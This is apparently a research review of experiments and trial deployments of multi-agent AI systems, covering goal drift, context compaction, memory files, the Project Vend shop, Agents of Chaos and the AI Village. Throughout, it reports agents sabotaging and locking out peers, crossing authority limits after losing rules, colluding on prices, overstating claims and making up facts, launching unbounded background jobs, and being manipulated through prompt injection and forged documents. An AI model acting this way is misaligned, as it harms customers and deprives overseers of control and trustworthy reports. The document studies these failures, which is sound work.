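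People caused most of the documented harm. *When Agents Talk* (2026) found that human actors got past the site's agent verification to run large campaigns of spam and prompt injection (hiding instructions in a post so that an agent reading it will follow them). Another analysis that Li cites found such instructions in 2.6% of content. Four accounts, probably under common control, produced 32% of all comments until the platform intervened and their share fell to 0.5%. The manifestos against humanity attracted more attention, but the research on them measured only what agents posted, not what they did afterwards on their owners' computers.

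For a company whose agents read a shared channel, prompt injection is a more immediate danger than drift. One planted message can reach every agent that reads the channel, without a long conversation or any gradual change in the model. An agent that can only post replies might repeat the message as spam, while one that also holds its owner's passwords could send them to a stranger on its first visit.

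## Experiments in which several agents share a job

The agents on Moltbook had a forum to read but no work to deliver, and the residents of Emergence AI's towns had jobs mostly in name. Other experiments give agents real assignments in controlled laboratory settings and vary how many agents share the work, whether their instructions conflict, how long they run and what they remember. The misconduct in these experiments is much closer to what a company would fear than anything in self-talk, but little of it builds up gradually.

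### One agent against a team

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same 12 jobs to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. Ten were consultancy assignments based on conduct that US federal agencies had penalised. In one, a bank wants more profit from consumer loans, and its data show that its most lucrative customers include low-income households and minority communities that keep refinancing. The agents in the team acted as managers, specialists and interns and emailed each other, and one of them wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and simulated their deliberations, so both versions had similar prompts.

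In the other two jobs, a project manager divided a programming task among coders, who approved each other's work. One product recommended news articles, and false articles tended to attract more views. The other product decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

Seven judge models scored the consultancy proposals for business value and ethics. The ethics score measures how well a proposal followed Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The researchers scored the software by running it on test data. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

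| Job | Claude Opus 4.1, business | Claude Opus 4.1, ethics | Claude Opus 4.5, business | Claude Opus 4.5, ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (ten scenarios) | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendation | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

The bank assignment produced one of the widest gaps between a single agent and a team. Shen and colleagues report that a single Opus 4.1 agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while the team scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics. The single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed financial health programmes instead. The team proposed finding customers through low-income postcodes, steering them into refinancing, and preparing paperwork to defend the scheme to regulators.

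The scoring method accounts for part of the contrast. A proposal loses points on the business rubric if it replaces the client's problem with a more ethical one, so an agent that declines the request scores lower on business and higher on ethics. Nobody carried out the proposals, so "more effective" means that judges thought a client would get more from them. The ethics gap is better established. Excluding every refusal reduced it only from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. Human raters who did not know which system had written each proposal also scored the teams lower, at 0.38 against 0.72.

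But the gap depends heavily on the model. With Opus 4.5, it nearly closed in two of the three settings. In the third, news recommendation, the single agent and the team improved by the same amount, so the gap stayed as wide. Sonnet 4 showed gaps similar to Opus 4.1's. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without a team, and GPT-5-mini's teams often failed even to send emails in the right format.

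Shen and colleagues blame the division of labour, because when a manager splits a job into tasks, any constraint that nobody writes into a task is lost. When some agents raised ethical concerns by email, others ignored them and then left them off later messages. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and then approve the work. One agent had built a balanced ranking method, yet approved another agent's plan that maximised misinformation.

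Some of these failures look more like plain mistakes. In one run, one agent promised in the team's documentation to minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked the most suspect articles first. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's top 50 articles and 20% of the single agent's, both above the assignment's 5% limit. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that weak coordination skills can produce what looks like misalignment. The result is the same for a customer, but better coordination might fix this kind of failure without any change in the model's values.

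The consultancy's layout made little difference across 90 sampled versions with 3 to 16 agents. In the software jobs, teams of two, four and eight Opus 4.1 agents all scored about 0.75 to 0.85 on ethics, compared with about 0.95 for a single agent. This looks like a single drop when the work is first divided, rather than a bias that compounds with each extra agent.

Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a small simulation that comes closer to drift. Five agents ran a service company after an outage at an important customer. The finance agent recorded the delay without naming the decision that had caused it. Engineering shortened finance's version further, and operations updated the work order from engineering's version. By the sixth round, the company's records no longer contained the cause of the delay, and its billing system had stopped the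 clock that should have triggered a credit review for the customer. All five agents had received the decisive evidence in round five, but none corrected the record. A single agent given the same scenario did not make this error.

The effect appeared only after the scenario had been rebuilt several times, so the result doesn't show how often it would occur. In the failed attempts, the agents kept the record accurate when they saw the raw evidence early, when they were prompted to revise outdated explanations, or when they could all read one shared memo. A shared channel can therefore protect a team if it holds the original evidence, because the agents then don't have to rely on what the last writer kept in a summary.

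### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports the harshest conduct in any of these experiments. The company's Frontier Red Team started three instances of one model, each on its own virtual machine, and told them to rewrite the same Python service on a fourth machine, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model and based the test on behaviour they had seen in a real deployment.

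Instances of every model tested came into conflict with each other. They soon treated each other's changes as deliberate obstruction, sabotaged each other's work and protected their own. They disguised their programs, shut down those of other instances and sometimes locked those instances out of the machine. This was escalation in the strict sense, because their methods became more aggressive as the conflict went on, and it happened during an ordinary software job.

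Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all agreed on a truce, or nothing was settled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were not settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

The truce figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because it covers only how each episode ended. In some Mythos episodes, one agent had already won by force before it reversed the lockout and negotiated, so the service's customers could have had an outage before the truce. Anthropic observes that more capable models can also take forceful action more quickly.

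The conflicts eased when an agent recognised that the others were following different orders and were not hostile. The agents then left messages in text files or in the notes attached to code changes, much as OpenAI's test agents met through an improvised channel in July 2026. They apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to decide. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they held a contest to see which language ran fastest. One agent looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour its own language, and the losers gave up the work their users had ordered. Anthropic observed what happened in the episodes that ended well but reports no test of remedies, such as telling the agents about each other at the start.

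Clearing the agents' contexts would probably not have stopped these fights, because the hostile programs kept running on the shared machine. A fresh instance would have found its work undone with no record of why. The operators would have had to restore the machine and decide which language they wanted. Shorter runs would have limited the damage but not prevented the fights, which started quickly.

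Instances of one model can also fail together without any conflict. In another of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time chose the same name for a new code branch. In a test with limited bandwidth, agents sent 2.4 million requests to a job queue, and the system accepted 117. Agents that competed as sellers agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. Without one, they still matched each other's prices through the public listings.

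Discussion didn't reliably make up for these shared habits. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all knew pointed to the wrong option, while the facts that only one agent knew pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models' groups. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. This is a reason for companies to give a reviewer the full evidence instead of adding reviewers who each see part of it.

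### Long runs and inherited transcripts

Experiments that change one feature at a time can show more precisely how a long run affects an agent. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) built the trading simulation that Menon and colleagues later extended, and described it in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. An agent pursued a temporary goal and then had to return to its main one. To test whether length alone caused drift, the researchers replaced the first phase with one long message that repeated a single token, and drift was low. Drift was higher when they kept the users' messages but replaced the agent's replies with repeated random sentences. They conclude that agents drift mainly because they continue the pattern in their transcript, and that the distance back to the original instruction matters less.

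Menon and colleagues also ran their handoff test with a temporary goal. GPT-4o-mini traded while that goal was in place and for ten steps afterward, and then another model took over. When the temporary goal had lasted 16 steps, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently returned to the correct goal within ten steps. When it had lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently did so.

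Most of the others had identified the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but they didn't sell the holdings their predecessor had bought. The equivalent in an insurance office would be an agent that applies the right standard to new claims but leaves the wrongly approved ones in place. Someone who sampled only recent decisions would miss those errors.

An agent's own past can have the same effect. After the agents had traded for profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the system prompt, which holds an agent's standing instructions, to make lower emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, as did Sonnet 4.5 when it reasoned before acting. A company that changes a policy during a long session should therefore check that the agent is following the new policy.

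Inherited drift was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where agents prioritised patients for treatment. Under the same kind of pressure as in the trading test, only Qwen3-235B drifted notably after a handoff. Agents had instructions to put insured patients first, and drift meant moving towards treating the sickest first. The test therefore measured disobedience to the operator, which isn't always harmful. The samples were also small, with ten runs per trading experiment and five in the emergency room.

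Long sessions also seem to make agents less thorough. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested agents on extended data analysis and found that they took 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a session than early on. They relied on what they had already built and checked less of it. Resetting the code environment helped agents whose accumulated work was poor but hurt those whose work was good. A reset on a fixed schedule would therefore make some runs worse.

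### Rules that compaction removes

A long enough run forces the harness to compact the context. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a workplace rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, and filled the session with routine work. The harness then summarised the history, and the user asked for the forbidden action. None of the seven models broke the rule while it was still in context, but after one compaction they broke it in 30% of runs. Agents that had never received the rule took the forbidden action in 47% of runs.

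The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 and 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 59% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5. Among the runs whose summaries Chen had a judge model examine, agents broke the rule in none of the 90 where it had survived and in 38% of the 315 where it was missing.

Chen then let one model write the summary and another act on it. DeepSeek broke the rules in 93% of runs when it worked from its own summary, but in only 13% when it worked from GLM's. GLM's rate rose from 7% with its own summary to 53% with DeepSeek's. Much of the apparent difference in how well the two models obeyed the rules therefore came from the summaries they worked from. A company that tests only the model that acts could miss this, especially if a cheaper model writes the summaries.

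Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules that exist only in the company's own instructions, such as a spending limit. The rise was 6 points for acts that models tend to refuse because of their training, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. The 30% figure is probably high for a typical harness, because Chen set a tight limit on the length of the summary. In a separate test, violations rose from 7% with a 300-word limit to 28% with a 15-word limit.

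Losing a rule does no harm unless the agent can also break it. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 1,800 simulated runs covering 16 kinds of office and technical work. The runs differed in how urgent the task was, whether the summary kept the limits on the agent's authority, and whether the software made a forbidden action available. The table shows how often agents carried out a forbidden action in the first six kinds of work.

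| | Forbidden action unavailable | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Limits still in context | 0% | 9% |
| Limits missing | 0% | 55% |

Urgency raised the overall rate only from 14.5% to 17.7%. In ten further kinds of work, agents with missing limits violated them in 62% of runs, while agents that kept the limits never did in 250 runs. In the four kinds with the highest rates, agents violated the limits in 87% of runs when the summary omitted them and in none of 100 runs when the compacted context kept them.

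The researchers removed the limits on purpose, so these rates describe what happens after a rule is lost. It is also debatable whether the agents lost control in any deeper sense. An engineer told to restore a failed service, but never told that the release owner must approve it, might do the same.

Other work suggests that summaries often lose such limits. On one of the test sets in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), summaries retained at most 28.6% of users' side constraints. In the paper's example of an email assistant, the summary dropped the user's constraint and described the job as deleting promotional mail and spam. When the user told the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval.

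In the algebra of drift, compaction was a weak reset that left most of the drift in place. These experiments show a more serious problem. Compaction can also delete the instructions that define good conduct, and misconduct can then appear in a single step. When Chen reinserted the rule after every compaction, which took only about 47 tokens, violations returned to 0%. They also stayed at 0% when the rule was in a system message that the harness did not compact. This works like a permanent version of the goal reminders in *Drift No More?*.

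### Memory files

Notes from sessions in which nothing went wrong can still cause problems. *The Memory Trap* (2026) compared agents in fresh sessions with and without memory from earlier harmless conversations. Agents with notes took irreversible actions in simulated high-stakes tasks without asking the user, and sometimes skipped safety checks. After conversations with users who wanted emotional support, agents missed mathematical errors and favoured the user's weaker poems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the weaker poem 55% of the time, up from 21%.

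This is the best experimental support so far for the worry that an insurance agent's own records could loosen its standards. No attacker planted the notes, and a habit that suited one job spread to another. But comparing agents with and without notes can't show whether the effect keeps growing as the notes accumulate.

*MemEvoBench* (2026) tested agents over three rounds with memories that contained misleading material. Agents behaved unsafely in 75.9% of tests in the first round, 75.2% in the second and 80.1% in the third, with no clear trend. When users also gave biased feedback, the rate rose from 71.6% to 84.9% and then 87.8%. The feedback seems to have caused this rise by rewarding the unsafe behaviour. However, the starting rates were so high that there was little room for any trend to show. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) also links accumulated memory to weaker safety behaviour and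 to reward hacking, where an agent pursues the signal that scores it instead of the result the user needs.

A company looking for such growth in its own logs could easily misread them. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) describes an agent whose handling of email changed over time because the emails changed, not because its memory grew. The researchers therefore saved read-only copies of the memory at different stages and tested the agent with each copy on the same requests. A company could likewise run its agent on the same 200 insurance cases with last month's memory and then with this month's, to see whether the changes in memory had affected its decisions.

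### Do the models that drift most in self-talk misbehave most at work?

No study has run the same models through self-talk and a shared job to test whether drift in the first predicts risk in the second, though a few Claude models happen to appear in both Anthropic's self-talk tests and one of the two team experiments.

| Model | Self-talk | Shared job |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 32% of conversations had spiritual endings | Consultancy teams scored 0.48 lower on ethics than one agent |
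| Claude Opus 4.5 | No spiritual endings | Consultancy teams scored 0.05 lower |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No spiritual endings; 57% ended in emoji loops | Most conflicts ended by force or never settled |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No spiritual endings; 66% ended in emoji loops | Most conflicts ended by force or never settled |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No spiritual endings; 55% looped on being unable to stop | Conflicts mostly settled within two hours |

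The first two rows fit the idea that drift in self-talk predicts problems in shared jobs. But Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did worst in the conflict test despite having no spiritual endings. The rate of loops of any kind predicts no better, because Mythos Preview got stuck in loops about as often as Opus 4.6 but settled most of its conflicts. Someone who chose the measure after seeing both columns could find either a match or a mismatch. Newer models also tended to do better in the shared jobs, so a model's age could explain an apparent link.

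Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini appear in both Ko and Geiping's debates and the trading simulation. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the more distinctive endings when it talked to itself, but of the two, only GPT-4o mini drifted unaided while trading. This is very weak evidence against a link, since a model can have distinctive endings without drifting far.

In a short test in the same trading simulation, Menon and colleagues gave models a goal in the system prompt and a contradictory one in a user's message, to see which they followed. The results were a poor guide to which models resisted drift. Only the two GPT-5 models followed the system prompt better than Qwen3-235B, yet Qwen3-235B was among the most likely to adopt a predecessor's drift. Self-talk resembles this kind of work less than that test did, so it needs direct evidence before anyone relies on it to rank models.

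Collecting that evidence would now take fairly little work, because Ying and colleagues have published their code. When agents could not see their limits, the five models tested crossed them in 30% to 92% of runs. That range is wide enough to rank the models clearly, and researchers could compare the ranking with a measure of self-talk chosen in advance. They should repeat the comparison with the limits visible to every agent, since most of the differences may then disappear.

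## Trial deployments with real tools and customers

The clearest case of a self-talk pattern inside a working business comes from a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, built and stocked the shop. Claudius, an agent that ran on a Claude model, chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. In the second phase of the experiment, Claudius had a manager, Seymour Cash, an agent that ran on the same model. The two agents sometimes messaged each other all night.

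### The overnight conversations

According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius lost money when it ran the shop alone on Claude Sonnet 3.7, partly because customers could talk it into discounts. For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5, gave Claudius customer records and the cost of every item in stock, and added the manager to press it for profit. The manager set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back through a Slack channel for the two agents.

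Some mornings, staff found that two agents, Claudius and Seymour Cash, had been writing to each other all night and had moved on to "eternal transcendence". In the published excerpt, they celebrate 12 hours and 47 minutes of work, $527 in revenue and an "infinite pipeline" on four continents. Seymour Cash announces the ultimate final achievement, and Claudius replies with an ultimate final confirmation. In *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, Andon Labs' founders Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund recall nights of messages in capital letters with endless emoji. When they grouped the agents' messages by meaning, a model labelled one cluster religious and existential.

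Anthropic notes that the agents' conversation resembled the "spiritual bliss" state from its self-talk tests. Their job affected the subject of the conversation more than its form. They wrote about revenue and targets but still praised each other in ever grander terms and couldn't stop.

Anthropic doesn't say which model wrote the shop's messages, so it's unclear whether the shop confirms that self-talk predicts behaviour at work. In Anthropic's self-talk tests, Sonnet 4 usually turned to consciousness, while the 4.5 generation never reached a spiritual ending. The tests therefore pointed to the right model if Sonnet 4 wrote the messages, but were falsely reassuring if Sonnet 4.5 did.

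The conditions at night were close to those of a self-talk experiment. Both agents ran on the same model, the channel stayed open with nobody reading it, and few customers would have been sending requests. Petersson guesses that after hours of back-and-forth, the agents' contexts filled with their own text instead of outside information, so they converged on the helpful assistant they had been trained to be.

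The only harm anyone reports from these nights is wasted tokens. Claudius had no access to a payment system, so a person checked every purchase, and Anthropic describes no order or loss that resulted from the conversations. The excerpt also mentions 27 notes about the agents' "journey". If the agents saved these where later sessions could read them, they could have influenced the next day's work.

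Anthropic says that firmer prompting eventually ended the rambling, but it doesn't give the wording or the date. The model also changed during the second phase, so the prompt may not be the only reason the rambling stopped. A limit on messages between the agents would have dealt with the cause more directly, but Anthropic doesn't report trying one.

### A manager that ran on the same model

The manager's record is useful evidence about supervision because Anthropic counted its decisions. After the manager started, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. Its refusal rate of roughly 11% was about as low as that of the human testers in Anthropic's approval-prompt experiment. The comparison is loose because some of the requests may have been good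 customer service, and nobody has published how many should have been refused.

Some of the leniency took another form, as the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Both give up all the revenue from a sale, whereas a discount gives up only part of it. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started to make money despite its manager. The manager may not even have caused the fall in discounts, because Claudius had better models and prompts by then and customers had grown tired of bargaining.

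According to Backlund, the manager would start out strict, then allow an exception when Claudius replied that a particular customer was in a difficult situation. After several rounds, the two held the same view. A reviewer that receives a request only once, with the evidence attached, has less opportunity to be gradually persuaded like this.

The two agents also shared blind spots, which adding more reviewers of the same kind does little to fix. When an engineer asked to lock in a price now for a large quantity of onions in January, both agents were ready to agree. Another staff member had to tell them that a 1958 US law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts. Anthropic thinks it makes sense that the manager had many of Claudius's weaknesses, since both ran on the same model.

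The *Wall Street Journal* tested both versions of the shop in its newsroom in late 2025. It reported, in an article republished by To Vima, that nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. Running alone on Sonnet 3.7, Claudius ended up more than $1,000 in debt. One reporter needed over 140 messages to persuade it to hold a free-for-all, and another cited a fake company rule and told it to stop charging.

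With Sonnet 4.5 and a manager, the shop at first refused requests for lower prices. Then a reporter supplied forged board papers suspending the manager's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius told the manager, which accepted the news after they discussed it, and the shop made everything free again. The manager added little protection because it didn't check the papers with anyone who would know. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, this shop could spend up to $80 at a time on its own, so human control was looser than in Anthropic's office.

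Anthropic had more success with changes that brought outside facts into each decision. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. This led to higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic promises. A third agent, which designed and ordered merchandise, also worked better than the manager, partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

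Newer models seem to share the work better. In the 2026 interview, Backlund says that with the latest Sonnet model, the manager ran new projects while Claudius handled daily requests. By then the agents could buy from Amazon themselves. Once, the manager told Claudius to leave a purchase to it, but Claudius had already started the checkout and saw the message too late. This failure involved no drift and didn't require bad judgement from either agent.

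### What the simulated shop had shown

Before the real shop opened, Andon Labs built a simulated one. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) used it to test how well ten model configurations could run a business and whether they could keep doing so over time.

Nine of the ten participants were language models, and the tenth was a person who did the same job for five hours. Each agent started with $500, paid $2 a day for its vending machine, and had to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. It could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save notes. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, and most models had five runs.

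The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the person. But its worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and every model had runs that went wrong. The trouble usually began when the agent assumed that an order had arrived because the delivery date had come, tried to stock the machine too early, and got an error. Instead of waiting or checking again later, it usually looked for a more dramatic explanation.

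In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had failed and declared it closed. When the $2 fee kept appearing, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly believed that a supplier had kept its money, and it shortened the notice in its legal threats from 30 days to one second. In both cases, a single agent with a job and tools escalated without a hostile partner.

The harness may have made the collapse worse. Whenever an agent stopped using its tools, the harness sent it the same short reminder to continue its mission. Claude 3.5 Sonnet first replied that the business was dead, then wrote mock crime records, and finally said that the laws of physics made the business impossible. Like the messages from the user who sent only "hi" in Anthropic's later test, the reminders required a reply but added no information. A task therefore keeps an agent grounded only while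 the agent is working on it.

Backlund and Petersson argue that overfull contexts don't explain the breakdowns. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day sales stopped and the day the context filled up was only 0.167. But with nine data points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.56 to 0.75. The measure also ignores what the context contains, and 30,000 tokens of an agent's own complaints may do more damage than the same amount of sales records. But in the later interview, Backlund says the main lesson was that very full contexts made the models break down.

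The real shop reproduced some of these failures. The table includes events from both of its phases.

| Type of failure | Simulated shop | Real shop |
|---|---|---|
| False belief about the business | Agents think that goods have arrived | Claudius invents a payment account and a conversation with a non-existent employee |
| Alarm sent to an authority | Emails to the FBI about a $2 fee | Emails to Anthropic's security team about its own identity |
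| Recovery through an outside cue | Gemini 2.0 Flash notices the date on an email and starts selling again | Claudius notices that it is April Fools' Day and returns to normal |
| Customers bargain for discounts | Impossible, because a formula decides what customers buy | A major cause of losses |
| Two agents talk all night | Impossible, because the agent has no manager | Happened repeatedly in the second phase |

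The identity episode happened in the first phase, when Claudius was the only agent. Anthropic reports that one night Claudius claimed to have visited the Simpsons' fictional address to sign a contract. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. It recovered by inventing a meeting in which security staff explained that it was all an April Fools' joke. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode, and warns that agents built on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons.

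The simulation therefore gave fair warning of false beliefs and dramatic reactions, but it missed the most expensive problem, persuasion, because its customers couldn't talk and so couldn't wear the agent down. It also couldn't reveal the overnight conversations, because it didn't include two agents with an open channel between them.

The simulated breakdowns have since become much rarer. The new version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a full simulated year, and Backlund says that models now survive it "all the time". *AutoVend* (2026), which tests agents on running many vending machines, describes another version, Arena, in which several agents compete with one machine each. Latent Space's summary of the interview lists lying, avoiding refunds and forming price cartels among the behaviour seen there. These agents were pursuing profit competently, so a test that checks only for collapse or strange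 language would miss this behaviour.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs' project grew into AI-run stores and cafés within a year. At the company's café in Stockholm, the agent in charge ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove, according to a company post quoted by Willison (2026). When staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. These were ordinary errors, and the staff who handled the goods caught them.

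### Agents that affected each other

In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that had email accounts, memory files and command-line access. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes eleven case studies from the trial and several attempts that the agents resisted. The agents used OpenClaw, the harness behind most Moltbook agents. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner and its own virtual machine, and could rewrite its own instructions.

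Many of the cases involve a person deceiving one agent, for instance by copying its owner's display name. The cases relevant to drift are those where agents influenced each other or kept running without a reason.

In one trial deployment, a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents continued for about an hour, then switched off the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going. By then they had designed a protocol for coordinating agents and written a skill for it, though nobody had asked them to. Pairs of GPT-5.2 instances did much the same when talking to each other.

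People can easily misread such exchanges. In an earlier incident, the agents' owner thought two of them were stuck in an endless loop and shut one down, but a person had been prompting them every few messages.

The agents started programs that could keep running after a conversation ended. When a researcher asked Ash to keep a file updated and watch it for changes, Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. Flux set up a job to check for messages from Ash indefinitely. As in Anthropic's conflict test, a context reset would not stop these programs, so a harness also needs a list of everything its agents have started.

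In a shared chat channel, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two. Ash correctly identified the mistake but did nothing about it. Flux worked out the problem after about six minutes.

In the most serious of these cases, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher later edited the document to add "holidays" on which agents had to behave in certain ways. Ash refused to follow them about half the time, but always complied once the researcher reworded the instructions. It sent Flux manipulative emails meant to make Flux shut down, and it removed people from the server. It also gave the link to another agent without being prompted.

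Ash's behaviour changed because a person edited the text it was reading, so this was an attack, not drift. But the incident shows how a bad instruction can survive resets and reach a second agent through a shared channel. A company could reduce the risk by keeping agents' standing instructions in files that only authorised staff can edit.

Caution can spread in the same way. The two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, received the same suspicious request to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira carried it out. After reading Mira's summary, Doug warned that the request was an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira said it would refuse such requests in future. The researchers could not find the new policy in Mira's memory files, so it may have been lost when the session ended.

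Doug and Mira also correctly rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor controlled the owner's chat account. But they checked the story by asking that same account, and each then treated the other's agreement as evidence. If the story had been true, both would have trusted the impostor. A company that looked only at the outcome would have recorded two independent successes.

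Gradual drift had little opportunity to develop in the trial. OpenClaw woke the agents every 30 minutes by default, but people initiated most of their actions, and the agents kept asking their owners for detailed instructions. The researchers also ignored OpenClaw's security advice that its agents aren't meant for use by several people at once. Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to establish that the vulnerabilities exist, and did not try to estimate failure rates.

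### A false claim that grew in memory

The AI Village, a longer-running trial, provides a better example of drift through shared memory. AI Digest runs the village, which now has 27 agents from several model families working eight hours a day on goals that last one to three weeks. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* is Kozobarich's account of following it as an outside observer.

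During a project to reduce global poverty, the agents built a website that checked whether people qualified for benefits, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automatic rejection. The agents recorded it as "social proof" that the tool was useful and saved this claim for future messages. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries and had cut screening time by 90%.

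Of these trials, this one comes closest to the worry about an insurance agent whose own records loosen its standards. Each version of the claim overstated the original evidence, and the claim stayed in the agents' memory and reached people outside the experiment. No adversary had planted it. Kozobarich calls the case extreme, and it was one campaign, so it can't show how often such claims grow. But the agents had tools, a goal and outside information, and still kept the false claim. The original email contained information that could have corrected it, but the agents' summaries had replaced the email.

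Human correction also failed in the Village when it contradicted the agents' shared records. The agents once spent a day looking for a document that didn't exist. When people told them this, they treated the correction as an attempt to mislead them, and a later history of the Village praised them for trusting their collective experience. So anyone at a company who corrects an agent in a chat should also check that the memory files have changed.

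### How much open-world trials can establish

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) make the general case for such trials in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. They define open-world evaluations as long, messy tasks, usually in real settings, where researchers study a few runs closely instead of scoring hundreds automatically, and they count Project Vend as an example. Their main argument is that a task specified precisely enough to become a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to optimise for, so scores can rise without the underlying ability improving. Benchmarks also leave out much of the disorder of real work.

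The shop supports this argument, since its simulation missed both the bargaining and the overnight conversations. But open-world trials are not the only way to learn how agents behave at work. Once designers knew that talkative customers and a second agent mattered, they could have added both to the simulation. Anthropic's conflict test did something similar with behaviour from a real deployment. Trials are best at finding problems that nobody thought to simulate, and experiments can then measure them.

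Kapoor and colleagues regard open-world evaluations as a complement to benchmarks. They acknowledge that most have a sample size of one, that others can't reproduce them exactly, and that differences between runs may exceed differences between models. These trials therefore can't rank models by how much they drift. Researchers may also miss episodes in the logs. Backlund says Andon Labs skims its logs, sometimes with help from models, and is probably missing some things.

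Many of the people in these trials were also trying to cause trouble. Anthropic's staff enjoyed tricking Claudius, the newspaper's reporters staged a fake boardroom coup, and the researchers in *Agents of Chaos* were invited to break things. The rate at which these agents gave away goods or secrets is therefore a poor estimate for an ordinary office. This matters much less for the overnight conversations and the Heifer claim, which required no adversary. The bigger weakness in that evidence is selection, because the people who ran or watched the trials published the most striking episodes without saying how many days were uneventful.

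In their own trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, then waited ten days for Apple's decision. It spent about $975 of its roughly $1,000 budget checking the review status. Opus 4.6 often fell into emoji loops in self-talk, but the researchers report nothing like that during this nearly idle wait. Instead, the agent shortened its memory files and passed the checks to subagents, which cut the cost from $35 to $3 an hour.

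One run can't rule out drift, and the agent knew that researchers were evaluating it. But the comparison suggests that idleness alone isn't enough to cause drift. Each status check returned a fact from Apple that the agent hadn't written, and there was no second agent replying to its every message. The agent did misbehave in a different way, by making up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking the researchers, who discovered this only when they read the logs.

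Andon Labs could now measure how often some of these incidents happen. Its founders say most of the leading AI companies have a vending machine run by a version of Claudius. Andon Labs could vary one condition at a time, such as whether the agents' channel closes at night or which model the manager runs on, and count the nights when conversations strayed from the shop's business. If nights are independent, about 30 nights without such a conversation would rule out a rate above one in ten with 95% confidence, but ruling out a rate above one in a thousand would take a single shop roughly eight years.

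## The July 2026 incident: OpenAI test agents and Hugging Face

The trial deployments involved at most a few dozen agents. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skill, and some found a way to message each other. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike models in self-talk, these agents had tools and a definite task, and OpenAI had meant each to work alone.

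The incident is useful as a natural experiment because several conditions varied without anyone planning a comparison. Some tasks could be solved and others apparently couldn't. The agents had different budgets and ran on more than one model, and OpenAI erased their shared channel partway through.

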